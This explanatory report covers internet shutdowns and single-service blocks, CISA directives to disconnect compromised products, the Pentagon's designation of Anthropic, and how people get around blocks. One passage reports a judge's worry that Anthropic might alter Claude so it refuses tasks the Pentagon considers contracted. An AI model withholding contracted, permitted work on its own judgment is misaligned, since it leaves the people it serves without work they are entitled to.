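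After the 88-day shutdown ended, Iranians had slower connections than before and struggled to reach Instagram and TikTok, Habibinia (2026) reported in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*. By September the authorities had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*, but the older blocks were still in place.

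Elsewhere, shutdowns have continued for much longer. Access Now found 75 shutdowns in 33 countries that ran from 2025 into 2026, up from 54 in 26 countries that ran from 2024 into 2025. The Internet Society's tracker, which uses different rules, listed 11 ongoing shutdowns in early 2026.

In October 2026, Rosson and Anthonio's *Deliberately forgotten* examined long internet shutdowns using anonymous testimony from places including Myanmar, Sudan and Gaza. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* reports that fighting may destroy equipment and disrupt the companies that run it, so that lifting the order does not restore service. The authorities may also keep controls in place after announcing that a shutdown is over. People in Ethiopia's Tigray region had disrupted access for more than two years during the civil war and now face new restrictions.

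War damage explains only some cases. The authorities on Annobón cut off the island after protests, and could presumably have restored access much sooner if they had wanted to. A time limit on the order would help in a case like that, if someone could enforce it. In a war zone, repair crews would also need to be able to reach the damaged equipment safely.

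## Court orders that block one online service

Blocks on a single service tend to outlast other shutdowns, often by years. But when a Brazilian judge ordered the social network X blocked in 2024, the block ended within six weeks because X eventually did what he had asked.

Courts usually block a service late in a dispute, after the company has refused an order to remove posts or hand over a user's messages. The judge can fine the company or hold its managers responsible if it has money or staff in the country, but otherwise a block may be the only pressure left. The servers are normally abroad, so the judge orders companies under the court's jurisdiction, usually internet providers, to block the service. Apple and Google can also remove the service's app from their stores, which prevents new downloads but leaves the app working on phones that already have it. The judge needs a law that permits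 these measures and should state what the company must do to get the block lifted.

### Brazil's blocks on WhatsApp

Judges in Brazil ordered four blocks on WhatsApp in 2015 and 2016, each because the company had not supplied data for a criminal investigation. A higher court overturned the first before it took effect. In December 2015 a judge near São Paulo ordered a 48-hour block, which an appeal judge ended after about 12 hours. The appeal judge thought it unreasonable to make millions of users suffer for the company's conduct, and suggested a bigger fine instead. A 72-hour block in May 2016 lasted about a day. The last block, in July 2016, had no end date, and the president of the Supreme Court lifted it within hours.

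By the time of the last two orders, WhatsApp had introduced end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The company said it could not read the messages and so could not hand them over. If that was true, it could not end the block by complying, and only an appeal could restore the service.

The Supreme Court then considered whether judges could order such blocks at all. In May 2020 two justices voted against blocking an app for failing to hand over encrypted messages. Justice Alexandre de Moraes asked for more time to study the case, which put it on hold. Four years later he ordered a much longer block.

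### The order against X

Moraes had been ordering X to suspend accounts he considered a threat to Brazilian democracy. In April 2024 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the platform would stop obeying these orders, and Moraes put him under investigation for obstructing justice. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office. It said that Moraes had threatened to jail its legal representative, and that Brazilians could still use the service.

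After X closed its office, the court had nobody in Brazil to hold responsible. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative and ordered the block on 30 August, after the deadline passed. He set out his reasons in a vote that reproduces the order (Moraes, 2024). Brazil's Civil Code requires a foreign company operating there to have a representative who can receive court papers. The country's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, makes platforms liable if they ignore a specific court order to remove content. Article 12 of that law allows a judge to temporarily suspend a service's activities.

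Article 12 is the weakest part of the argument. It penalizes breaches of the law's rules on personal data and private communications, but this dispute was about accounts and X's lack of a representative. Justice Rosa Weber had read the article narrowly when she voted in the WhatsApp case. Moraes could reply that the same rules require any service collecting data in Brazil to respect Brazilian law, and X was openly refusing to.

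He justified the urgency by citing the local elections in October, when he expected X to expose voters to large amounts of disinformation. (He also quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence, which had little to do with the case.) X was still offline when Brazilians voted in the first round on 6 October.

Moraes told the head of Anatel, the telecoms regulator, to implement the block immediately and report back within 24 hours. The block would last until X had obeyed the outstanding orders, paid its fines and named a representative. The order also gave internet providers, Apple and Google five days to make X unusable, and required Apple and Google to remove VPN apps, which can get around a block. Moraes suspended these requirements the same day, because X might still comply and he wanted to spare other companies needless disruption. But he kept a fine of R$50,000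 a day, about $8,900 according to Fortune (2024), for anyone who used a VPN or a similar tool to reach X.

Anatel's instructions were enough to take X offline. Yachmeneva's *Brazil blocked Twitter/X* analyses tests that volunteers ran for OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. From 31 August, more than 25 networks were blocking X, some by IP address and others by domain name.

Moraes had acted alone, so a panel of the court reviewed the order a few days later and upheld it. Justice Flávio Dino argued from national sovereignty that Brazil's courts decide what Brazilian law means, as reported in Agência Brasil's *Supreme Court upholds suspension of X in Brazil* (2024). Justice Luiz Fux agreed to the block but thought the decision should not apply to people and companies that had taken no part in the case, according to Brasil de Fato.

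### Starlink and the return through Cloudflare

Musk's satellite internet company, Starlink, was also one of the providers that had to block X. On 24 August Moraes had frozen Starlink's assets, ruling that it was liable for X's fines because the two companies belonged to one economic group under Musk's command. The ruling is questionable, since Starlink's parent company, SpaceX, had other shareholders with no say in how X was run.

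Starlink refused to block X on 1 September but reversed its decision two days later, according to Barreto's *Starlink reverses stance, begins blocking X in Brazil* (2024). It still called the freeze on its accounts illegal. The court could not reach Starlink's satellites, but Anatel could eventually have seized equipment at its 23 ground stations in Brazil, according to Euronews (2024). On 11 September Moraes had R$18.35 million moved from X's and Starlink's frozen accounts to the treasury, and the accounts were then released, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024).

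A week later X worked again for many Brazilians because it had moved its traffic to Cloudflare, which delivers other firms' websites through its own worldwide network. X's addresses now changed constantly, and banks and other large services used the same ones. The Brazilian providers' association said its members could not block those addresses without also cutting off the other services, according to Axios' *X calls return to Brazil amid ban "inadvertent"* (2024).

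X called its return inadvertent and said it had needed a new supplier because the block had cut its staff off from the equipment that served Latin America. Moraes thought the move was deliberate. He ordered X to stop using Cloudflare and similar networks to evade the block, or pay R$5 million a day, as Agência Brasil (2024) reported. Anatel expected to restore the block soon, according to The Star's *Elon Musk finds a (temporary) way around Brazil’s X ban* (2024).

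### How X got back online

By 21 September X had named a representative and suspended the accounts. It still owed fines, and paid them into the wrong bank account, causing further delay. The court confirmed the payment on 7 October, according to Brasil de Fato. The fines totalled about R$28.6 million, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024).

Moraes lifted the block the next day and gave Anatel 24 hours to have access restored. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports that access returned gradually, and that some providers finished restoring it a day later. Yachmeneva dates the return to 11 October, so some networks probably took even longer.

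Money seems to have been the main reason X gave in. Brazil was its third-largest market, and an analyst told NPR (2024) that X needed Brazilian advertisers more than they needed X. A company with few customers in the country would have had much less reason to comply.

### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the block is that milder measures had failed. X could appeal against the orders, but it had announced that it would disobey them, ignored the fines and closed the office that the court could hold responsible. The government's lawyers argued that the block was meant to enforce rulings, not to restrict opinions, according to Expresso Carioca's *AGU defende manutenção da suspensão da rede social X no Brasil*. Even the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil called the block proportionate, because X had repeatedly disobeyed the court.

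X's users in Brazil lost the service whatever the aim of the order. X had 24.3 million users there in 2023, according to Lawfare. The Inter-American Law Review cites a declaration by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that blocking a whole platform is an extreme measure and must meet strict legal requirements.

Critics also attacked the orders that X had refused to obey. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee in the US Congress reported that Moraes regularly demanded the worldwide removal of accounts, and that his targets were often critics of his own court. The committee was hardly neutral, but its complaint matters because if a removal order is unlawful, blocking a platform to enforce it adds to the harm. Moraes had also issued the orders, opened the investigation into Musk and chosen the penalty, so it was especially important that other judges review his work quickly.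 They did so only after X had gone offline.

The VPN fine is much harder to defend. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre decisão do STF sobre VPNs* (2024) supported the block but objected to the fine. Brazil's bar association challenged the fine for creating an offence that applied to an indefinite number of people outside the case, according to a filing at the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2024). X's daily fine for evading the block was only 100 times the fine for one person who used a VPN, perhaps only to read the news.

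### Turkey's blocks, from YouTube to Grok

When Brazil's prosecutor-general supported the block, he cited a press report that Musk had obeyed hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint. Turkey has blocked large platforms since 2007. In May 2008 an Ankara court blocked YouTube over videos that insulted Atatürk, the republic's founder, and the block lasted until late 2010.

In March 2014 the Turkish authorities blocked Twitter and then YouTube, after users spread leaked recordings that embarrassed the government. The telecoms authority blocked all of Twitter, relying on court orders about particular pages. The Constitutional Court ruled on 2 April that the Twitter block violated freedom of expression, and the site returned the next day. The court ruled against the YouTube block in May.

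The same court took much longer to rule on Wikipedia. The authorities blocked the site in April 2017 because of articles about alleged links between the Turkish state and jihadist groups in Syria. Wikipedia encrypts its connections, so a provider can tell that someone is visiting the site but not which article they are reading. The government could therefore block whole language editions but not single pages, and it blocked every edition. Wikipedia refused to delete the articles. The Constitutional Court did not rule the block unlawful until December 2019, and readers regained access on 15 January 2020.

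In July 2025 an Ankara court ordered a block on content from Grok, xAI's chatbot, after its replies to users on X insulted President Erdoğan and Atatürk. The order covered about 50 posts and left the chatbot itself available.

This was far narrower than the Wikipedia block, but it could do little about Grok. A court can list only posts that already exist, and the chatbot can write a similar insult to the next person who asks. To prevent that, a judge would have to order xAI to change the model or its instructions, or block Grok altogether.

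### Three rulings from Strasbourg

People accidentally affected by blocks have complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had set out to block one website that insulted Atatürk's memory. The site was hosted on Google Sites, a free service, and the telecoms authority said it could only block the whole service. Yıldırım, who kept his academic work there, lost access to his own site. The European court ruled in his favour, holding that judges must check whether a narrower measure would work and weigh the damage to unrelated sites and their users.

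*Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015) concerned Turkey's block on YouTube from 2008 to 2010. The block was not aimed at the three law academics who complained, but they used YouTube in their work and no other site was a real substitute, so the European Court of Human Rights agreed to hear them. They won because Turkish law at the time did not let a judge block an entire platform over particular videos. An active user can therefore challenge a block on a platform, and the state needs a law that specifically allows such a block.

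*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) arose after Russian authorities blocked the IP address of a site with stories about cannabis. This also blocked Kharitonov's publishing news site, which shared the address. The court held that sharing an address with an unlawful site is not a legal ground for blocking a lawful one. It also held that the law must protect the owners of lawful sites caught by a block, for instance by notifying them and letting them challenge it.

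### Over-blocking in Russia and Spain

Russia's failed attempt to block Telegram shows how much a block on one service can disrupt others. A Moscow court ordered the block in April 2018 because Telegram would not give the FSB the means to decrypt messages. Within about two weeks, the regulator had blocked nearly 20 million IP addresses. This took online shops and other businesses offline, but Telegram kept working for most users. The regulator dropped the block in June 2020.

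The judge had named only one app, Telegram. The regulator caused the over-blocking by adding addresses to the block as Telegram moved to new ones, and it did not have to ask the court again before each addition.

In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona allowed the Spanish football league LaLiga and its broadcasting partner to have internet providers block addresses that carried pirated matches. Some pirate sites used Cloudflare, so from February 2025 providers blocked Cloudflare addresses during matches, which also blocked lawful websites that shared them. Thousands of addresses could be unreachable on a match weekend. Small shops' websites and software developers' tools were unavailable for a few hours, until the matches ended.

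Cloudflare and a group of security specialists asked the court to cancel the order, but it refused in March 2025, saying they had not proved any harm. The owner of an online shop that goes offline for two hours on a Saturday may never find out why, and is even less likely to collect evidence for a court in Barcelona. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the Kharitonov ruling, which held that the law should protect the owners of lawful sites. That ruling formally binds only Russia, but Spain has signed the same human rights convention.

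Brazil's internet providers faced the same problem when X moved to Cloudflare. They warned that blocking X would also take down banks' websites, which would be harder to ignore than losing a small shop's site.

### What ends a block

Access Now put the United States on its list because TikTok went offline there for 14 hours in January 2025. Rosson and Anthonio count this as a shutdown because a law required it. President Biden had signed the law, and the Supreme Court had upheld it on national security grounds. Under the law, TikTok would lose access to American app stores and hosting companies unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold the app's US business. President Trump let the app return before ByteDance had sold, and kept postponing enforcement while US firms negotiated to take control of TikTok's American data and algorithms. The parties completed a joint venture deal in January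 2026.

Brazil and Venezuela both blocked X in August 2024. Brazil's block ended in October, while Venezuela's continued throughout 2025, with all the country's major providers complying. Venezuela imposed its block after protests over a disputed presidential election, a dispute X could not settle by paying a fine or appointing a lawyer. TikTok could also do nothing but wait when France blocked it in New Caledonia.

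X's case was different because the company could meet each of Moraes's conditions, and the court could easily check whether it had named a representative, suspended the accounts and paid its fines. The judges who blocked WhatsApp had also been clear about what they wanted, but WhatsApp said it was technically impossible.

A company should sometimes refuse a condition even when it is clear and possible to meet. Wikipedia could have ended its block in Turkey at any time by deleting a few articles, and it was right not to. Nepal's block on 26 unregistered platforms set off mass protests, and the government lifted it after four days. More than 75 people reportedly died in the uprising as a whole. A block that lasts until the company complies therefore also needs a court that can strike down a bad demand, and do so faster than Turkey's did for Wikipedia.

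The same applies to an AI company ordered to keep a model offline. If the order lasts until the model is "safe", the company cannot know when it has done enough, and officials can always ask for more. The company can work on a specific fix if the order names the fault and the test that would show it has been fixed. A judge can then tell whether the government lifts the order once the model passes.

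## CISA emergency directives to disconnect compromised systems

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has at least twice ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect a vulnerable product within days. Each order also said what agencies had to do before using the product again, much as Brazil's Supreme Court told X how to end its block. These orders draw far less criticism than internet shutdowns. But US officials have also ordered agencies to remove products made by specific companies, first Kaspersky and later Anthropic, and both companies sued.

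### What the law allows

In December 2015, Congress authorized the secretary of homeland security to issue an emergency directive when a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident seriously endangers an agency's information security (44 U.S.C. § 3553(h)). Another statute passes this power to CISA's director. A directive can require "any lawful action" in the operation of a system that handles agency information, so it can require disconnecting the system.

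Reasonable suspicion is a low bar, but the law sets limits that Section 706 lacks. A directive must state its reasons and duration, use the least intrusive means to secure the systems, and last as short a time as practicable. The secretary must report on the directives to Congress each year. If a directive would probably work too slowly against an imminent threat, the secretary can use the government's intrusion-prevention tools on an agency's systems, but must tell Congress within seven days.

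The power doesn't cover private companies' own systems, systems run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, or national security systems, such as those that control weapons or hold classified information. It does cover a system that a contractor runs for an agency, but CISA addresses the directive to the agency.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, tells cloud companies that serve the government about directives. In October 2025, FedRAMP (2025) "requested" that they check for vulnerable equipment made by F5. By April 2026, FedRAMP (2026) was telling companies that they "must" act on another directive, but the only penalty it mentioned was a public notice that a company was not following its rules.

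CISA could therefore tell civilian agencies to stop using a hosted AI model, but it could not make the provider switch the model off for everyone else. (Some legislators want to give CISA a role over AI companies.)

Emergency directives usually give agencies days or hours to act. For less urgent problems, the government uses binding operational directives, which set standing security rules for the same agencies. It issued eight of these between 2015 and early 2020, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. One from February 2026 gives agencies 12 to 18 months to replace firewalls, routers and similar devices that their makers no longer support, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026).

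### SolarWinds, December 2020

On 13 December 2020, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or power down Orion, a SolarWinds product that monitors network traffic. Attackers had hidden malicious code in it, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to CISA's *ED 21-01*, disconnection was "the only known mitigation measure currently available".

Agencies had to disconnect Orion immediately, and their chief information officers had less than 36 hours, until noon on Monday, to confirm that this was done. Agencies with the right staff first copied the machines' memory to preserve evidence. SolarWinds was preparing a patch, but CISA told agencies not to reinstall the patched version of Orion until they received further guidance.

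The first order turned out to be too broad. By 18 December, CISA had established that only some of the versions it had ordered offline contained the malicious code. In January it set conditions for using Orion again, based on what had happened on each network:

- If a network had never run an infected version, the agency could use Orion after upgrading it.
- If an infected copy had contacted the attackers but they had done nothing more, the agency had to show this through a forensic investigation, report to CISA and rebuild the system.
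- If the attackers had gone further, the machines had to stay disconnected while the agency consulted CISA, which could set extra conditions.

The National Security Agency checked that the new version no longer contained the malicious code. CISA still warned that Orion might be unsafe, because the attackers had long had access to SolarWinds' development process and were probably well placed to find other weaknesses in the code. It required agencies to accept that risk explicitly and to keep Orion cut off from the public internet.

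Agencies had to send two more status reports in January 2021. Those with serious intrusions had until 16 July to finish removing the attackers, seven months after the order to disconnect. The agencies reported to CISA, not the public, so it is hard to tell how many met the original deadline.

### Ivanti, January and February 2024

CISA began more cautiously with two products from the software company Ivanti. Connect Secure lets staff reach their office network from elsewhere, and Policy Secure controls which devices may join a network. Ivanti disclosed two flaws in these products on 10 January 2024, and several groups of attackers were soon exploiting the flaws widely. CISA's *ED 24-01* (2024), issued on 19 January, gave agencies until the end of 22 January to install a temporary fix. Agencies then had to run a tool that looked for signs of intrusion, and remove a device from the network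 only if they found any.

Some attackers soon found ways around the fix and the tool. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* ordered agencies to disconnect every copy of both products by 11.59 pm on 2 February. The SolarWinds deadline had been shorter, although SecurityWeek's *CISA Sets 48-Hour Deadline for Removal of Insecure Ivanti Products* called the order unprecedented.

To reconnect a device, an agency had to reset it to its factory settings, rebuild it with a supported version of the software, and replace the passwords, keys and certificates that attackers might have stolen. The agency did not need CISA's approval to reconnect, so a well-staffed agency could restore its service quickly. Agencies had to report their progress by 5 February. They also had to assume that attackers had taken over the user accounts linked to the devices, and reset those accounts' passwords by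 1 March.

On 9 February, after Ivanti reported another flaw, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* required agencies that had reconnected their devices to install a new update within three days. It also warned that a sophisticated attacker might keep access after a factory reset, which cast doubt on the main condition for reconnecting. Any agency that had not yet disconnected its devices had to do so at once, which suggests CISA wasn't sure that every agency had met the deadline a week earlier.

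### Cisco firewalls, September 2025

On 25 September 2025, CISA issued *ED 25-03*, a directive on Cisco's ASA firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network. Attackers were using previously unknown flaws to take control of the firewalls, and could alter a device's read-only memory so that their access survived restarts and upgrades. Agencies had until 11.59 pm the next day to send CISA a copy of the working memory of every internet-facing ASA hardware firewall.

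If the copy showed an intrusion, the agency had to disconnect the firewall from the network immediately but leave it switched on, presumably because turning it off would destroy evidence. It then had to work with CISA to remove the attackers. Firewalls that showed no intrusion could stay in service after an update, except for older models that Cisco was about to stop supporting. Agencies had to disconnect those permanently by 30 September. An agency that needed one for a critical mission could keep it temporarily if it installed the latest update, explained the need to CISA and planned to retire the device. All agencies had to submit a full inventory by 2 October.

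This order was more precise than the one for SolarWinds, but agencies carried it out badly. In November, CISA found that some devices agencies had reported as "patched" were still running vulnerable software, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

Even a correct update did not always remove the attackers. In April 2026, CISA disclosed that they had planted malware called FIRESTARTER on one agency's Cisco device before the September directive and used it to return in March, The Record reported. CISA then told agencies to check their devices again by 24 April and hard-reset them by 30 April, according to SecurityWeek. FedRAMP told cloud companies to do this by unplugging the power supply, because an ordinary restart would leave the malware in place.

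### Newer directives and the end of old ones

In February 2026, CISA issued an emergency directive on Cisco's SD-WAN systems, which organisations use to manage networks across many sites. Agencies had to list their affected systems by the end of the next day and update them by 5 pm the day after that, according to MeriTalk. They also had to look for intruders and rebuild any system where an attacker had gained full control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*. CISA (2026) added requirements on 11 March. Updates were available from the start, so CISA had less reason to order a general disconnection.

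Emergency directives often have no fixed end date. The Ivanti directive, for example, runs until CISA determines that every agency has completed the required steps, or otherwise ends it. In January 2026, CISA retired ten older directives, according to ExecutiveGov, including the SolarWinds directive, which had been in force for five years. Five years is hard to call the shortest practicable period, but it did little harm because agencies had long been able to use Orion again.

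Deadlines may get shorter. In June 2026, CISA merged two binding directives into a new one on security updates and warned that AI may reduce the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

### The removal of Kaspersky

In September 2017, the acting secretary of homeland security issued a binding operational directive requiring civilian agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, out of concern that the Russian government could exploit the company's access to federal computers. Agencies did not have to start removing the products for 90 days, far longer than CISA later gave them for SolarWinds.

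Kaspersky could not end the ban with a patch, because the problem was Russia's possible influence over the company. A few months later, Congress enacted a broader ban.

Kaspersky challenged both the directive and the law. Kollar-Kotelly (2018) dismissed both cases in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al*, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in an opinion by Tatel (2018). Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids, but the court held that the law was meant to protect federal computers.

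Kaspersky lacked standing to challenge the directive because Congress's ban would have kept the company out of federal systems even if a judge had cancelled the directive. The courts therefore never decided whether the directive was lawful. In 2019, Congress made binding operational directives easier to issue by clarifying that the secretary need not notify a private company first.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

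The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 began with a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

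President Trump then announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) reported that several agencies, including civilian ones, immediately began dropping Anthropic's products. They did so even though the government had issued no formal instructions to carry out Trump's post, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

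The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in letters dated 3 March. Three days later, its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days. The letters relied on two laws. Section 3252 gives the company no notice or chance to reply, and limits court review when the government restricts disclosure of its decision. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act normally gives the company 30 days' notice and lets it seek review in the D.C. Circuit. Lawfare knew of no American company that the government had previously designated under either law.

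Anthropic sued over both designations, and the courts disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California (section 3252) | D.C. Circuit (2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | Blocked enforcement of the ban for the time being | Refused to suspend the designation |
| August–September | Held that the designation was unlawful | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

MeriTalk reported that after the spring rulings, contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that Anthropic could work with other agencies.

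Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the California judge found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". The Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The judge also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

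The D.C. Circuit majority thought the fear was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not do tasks the Pentagon considered part of the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude despite the loss in California. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

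The Pentagon has a good argument that it should not have to depend on a supplier whose terms it rejects. But it could have ended the contract and bought another model. A designation restricts what contractors may use in Pentagon work and marks the company as a security risk, so it needs evidence of a threat, not just a disagreement over terms. The 180-day deadline suggests the Pentagon did not consider Claude an immediate danger. Claude stayed online for the public throughout, unlike the two Anthropic models that a separate government order took offline in June.

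### Why these orders draw little human rights criticism

When CISA orders agencies to disconnect a firewall, the government is managing its own equipment, and nobody loses a place to speak. The order names a product, often down to the version, and includes instructions for restoring it. An Indian shutdown order, by contrast, may cut off everyone within several kilometres of a protest.

The Kaspersky and Anthropic orders also concerned government systems, but the government can seriously harm a company by calling it a security risk. Neither company could restore its position with a software update. In Anthropic's case, the judge in California found that the government was punishing the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. An order about the government's own computers can therefore violate free speech, in this case the supplier's.

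CISA's technical directives can also disrupt agencies' work. Agencies that disconnected Ivanti's products lost a way for staff to work remotely, and those that disconnected Orion lost a tool for watching their networks while searching for intruders. People who depend on an agency's services may have to wait longer while its staff rebuild machines. The directives on SolarWinds, Ivanti and Cisco included no estimate of this disruption, but agencies could limit it by restoring systems as soon as they met the conditions for doing so.

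A more serious criticism is that disconnection comes too late. CISA ordered Ivanti's products offline three weeks after the company disclosed the flaws. Attackers were exploiting the Cisco flaws well before the September directive, according to SC Media's *Cisco ASA firewalls still under attack; CISA issues guidance for patch*. CISA could have ordered a general disconnection of Ivanti's products sooner, but a temporary fix was available, and the law required it to use the least intrusive means. Acting sooner also means acting on less information. In the SolarWinds case, CISA had agencies disconnect some versions that turned out to be clean.

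Even a prompt disconnection does not remove attackers who have already stolen passwords or moved to other machines, so the Ivanti directive required agencies to replace passwords and keys and to search connected systems for intruders. Similarly, if someone had used a hosted AI model to break into other systems before it was ordered offline, the owners of those systems would still have to find and remove the intruder.

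## How people get around shutdowns and blocks

People who lose WhatsApp, or their whole connection, often try to regain access, whereas a government agency's staff have little reason to resist when CISA orders the agency to disconnect a firewall. Which workarounds succeed depends on how much of the network is still running.

| Means | Block on one service | Approved list or blackout | What it needs |
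|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Usually works, until the authorities block the VPN too | Usually fails | An open connection abroad |
| Foreign mobile network | Works | Works | A foreign SIM card and a tower in range |
| Satellite link | Works, unless the satellite company applies the block | Works, unless jammed | A terminal |
| Mesh app | Cannot reach the service | Carries messages between nearby phones | Many users close together |

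### VPNs and similar tools

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a server in another country, which passes it on to the blocked site. The local internet provider can see the connection to that server but not where the traffic goes next, so a filter that checks for Facebook's name or address lets it through.

Governments respond by blocking the VPN servers, and developers have built tools that are harder to block. Tor sends traffic through several volunteers' computers. Its Snowflake system adds many short-lived relays, some running in volunteers' web browsers, so any list of their addresses soon goes out of date. Psiphon switches between several ways of connecting. Even so, Iran had blocked both Tor and Psiphon before its January 2026 shutdown, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026).

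VPNs and other circumvention tools all need some route out of the country. During Iran's blackout of June 2025, international traffic fell by about 90%, but millions of people kept partial access because digital rights groups gave them a variety of tools. In January 2026 the government's filter let almost nothing through, and no tool that relied on an ordinary connection worked. By 27 January more VPNs were working again, and Iranians needed such tools to reach Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X.

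VPN companies often report a surge in sign-ups after a block. The surge shows that people want to get around the block, but not how many succeed, since one person may sign up for several VPNs before finding one that connects.

Some governments also punish people for using VPNs. Tanzania passed a law against VPN use in 2020, and Brazil's Supreme Court threatened to fine VPN users during its block on X. Rosson and Anthonio report a two-month ban on unauthorised VPNs in Kashmir, starting on 29 December 2025.

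### Mobile networks across the border

A phone near a border can sometimes connect to a mobile tower in the next country. With a SIM card from that country, its traffic never passes through the domestic operators, so the connection survives even a blackout. But this works only within range of the foreign towers. Further inland, a foreign SIM has to use a domestic operator's towers and loses service when they go down. (While the towers are up, it may still get past the filters, because roaming traffic usually travels back to the foreign operator before it reaches the internet.)

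The neighbouring government can cut these cross-border connections too. In 2025 Chinese authorities cut off mobile internet and phone lines in border villages in Myanmar's Kachin State during fighting there. That June, during a border dispute, Cambodia cut off internet service from Thai providers, and Thailand ordered its providers to stop serving Cambodia.

Thailand twice cut off internet, phone lines and electricity to places just inside Myanmar to stop online scams. The scam centres switched to satellite internet and their own generators, and sold electricity to residents at a large markup. The cuts may well have hurt the residents more than the scammers.

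### Satellite links

A satellite link bypasses the national operators. The user's terminal, a small dish, exchanges radio signals with satellites about 550 km up. The satellite company can still apply a block, as Starlink eventually did with X in Brazil.

The best-documented case is Iran, where Starlink is illegal. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) cites reports that people covertly activated many Starlink dishes during the June 2025 shutdown. Ahmad Ahmadian, who runs a non-profit that helps Iranians get around censorship, gave NPR an estimate of some 50,000 terminals in the country by January 2026. SatNews' *SpaceX Activates Free Starlink Service in Iran Amid National Internet Blackout* (2026) puts the number at 50,000 to 100,000. Nobody can count smuggled terminals accurately, but even the higher figure is only about one for every 900 Iranians. Several people can share a terminal,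 and activists said that SpaceX had waived its subscription fees, though the company did not confirm this to NPR.

Iran's government tried to jam Starlink. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, said users were losing 80% of their packets, the small units in which data travels. That figure is based on anonymous reports from users in Iran, according to Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks*. Euronews reported losses of up to 40% in parts of Tehran. An expert quoted by Supercluster said the government probably jammed GPS, which a terminal uses to work out its position before it can connect to a satellite.

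Iran's jamming of Starlink was patchy. A user in western Iran told Reuters that the service was largely unaffected in border towns (Al-Monitor, 2026). Researcher Mahsa Alimardani said most of the unofficial material leaving Iran in the first days had probably come through Starlink (Newswav, *How Iran is ‘jamming’ Starlink satellites*).

The threat of prison may deter more people than the jamming does. Owning a terminal can bring six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten can bring up to ten years. Under a law passed after the June 2025 war, the penalty may be death if a court finds that the user was spying or acting against the regime. A dish is also hard to hide. Some newer Starlink satellites can connect directly to ordinary phones without a dish, but Aceto and colleagues found no reports that Iranians had been able to use this in January.

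Other authorities have acted against satellite internet. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 cut-offs in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. Eight were in Myanmar, where six groups closed Starlink cafés, arrested owners or confiscated equipment. Some were resistance forces, which said they wanted to stop leaks of information about the army's airstrikes. Syria's government confiscated terminals that served more than 5,000 people, and the Houthis in Yemen demanded that residents hand theirs over. Chad suddenly demanded permit fees, which for three days cut off two refugee camps that had no internet service except Starlink.

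These authorities mostly targeted the equipment or its owners rather than the signal, because police can confiscate dishes. Tanzania instead included satellite internet in its nationwide shutdown order of October 2025. Such an order is simpler than confiscation if the satellite company obeys, since the company can switch off every terminal in the country at once.

### Mesh networks

In a mesh network, a message passes from phone to phone over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi until it arrives. No operator is involved, so the network can keep working in a blackout. But it cannot reach the outside world unless someone in the chain has another connection.

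Protesters have tried several of these apps. Bitchat came out in July 2025, and demonstrators in Nepal were using it within months, according to *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025). People downloaded Noghteha, an Iranian version of Bitchat, more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January 2026. Iran went offline on the evening of the 8th, so many of these people presumably got the app in the last hours before the blackout or were outside the country.

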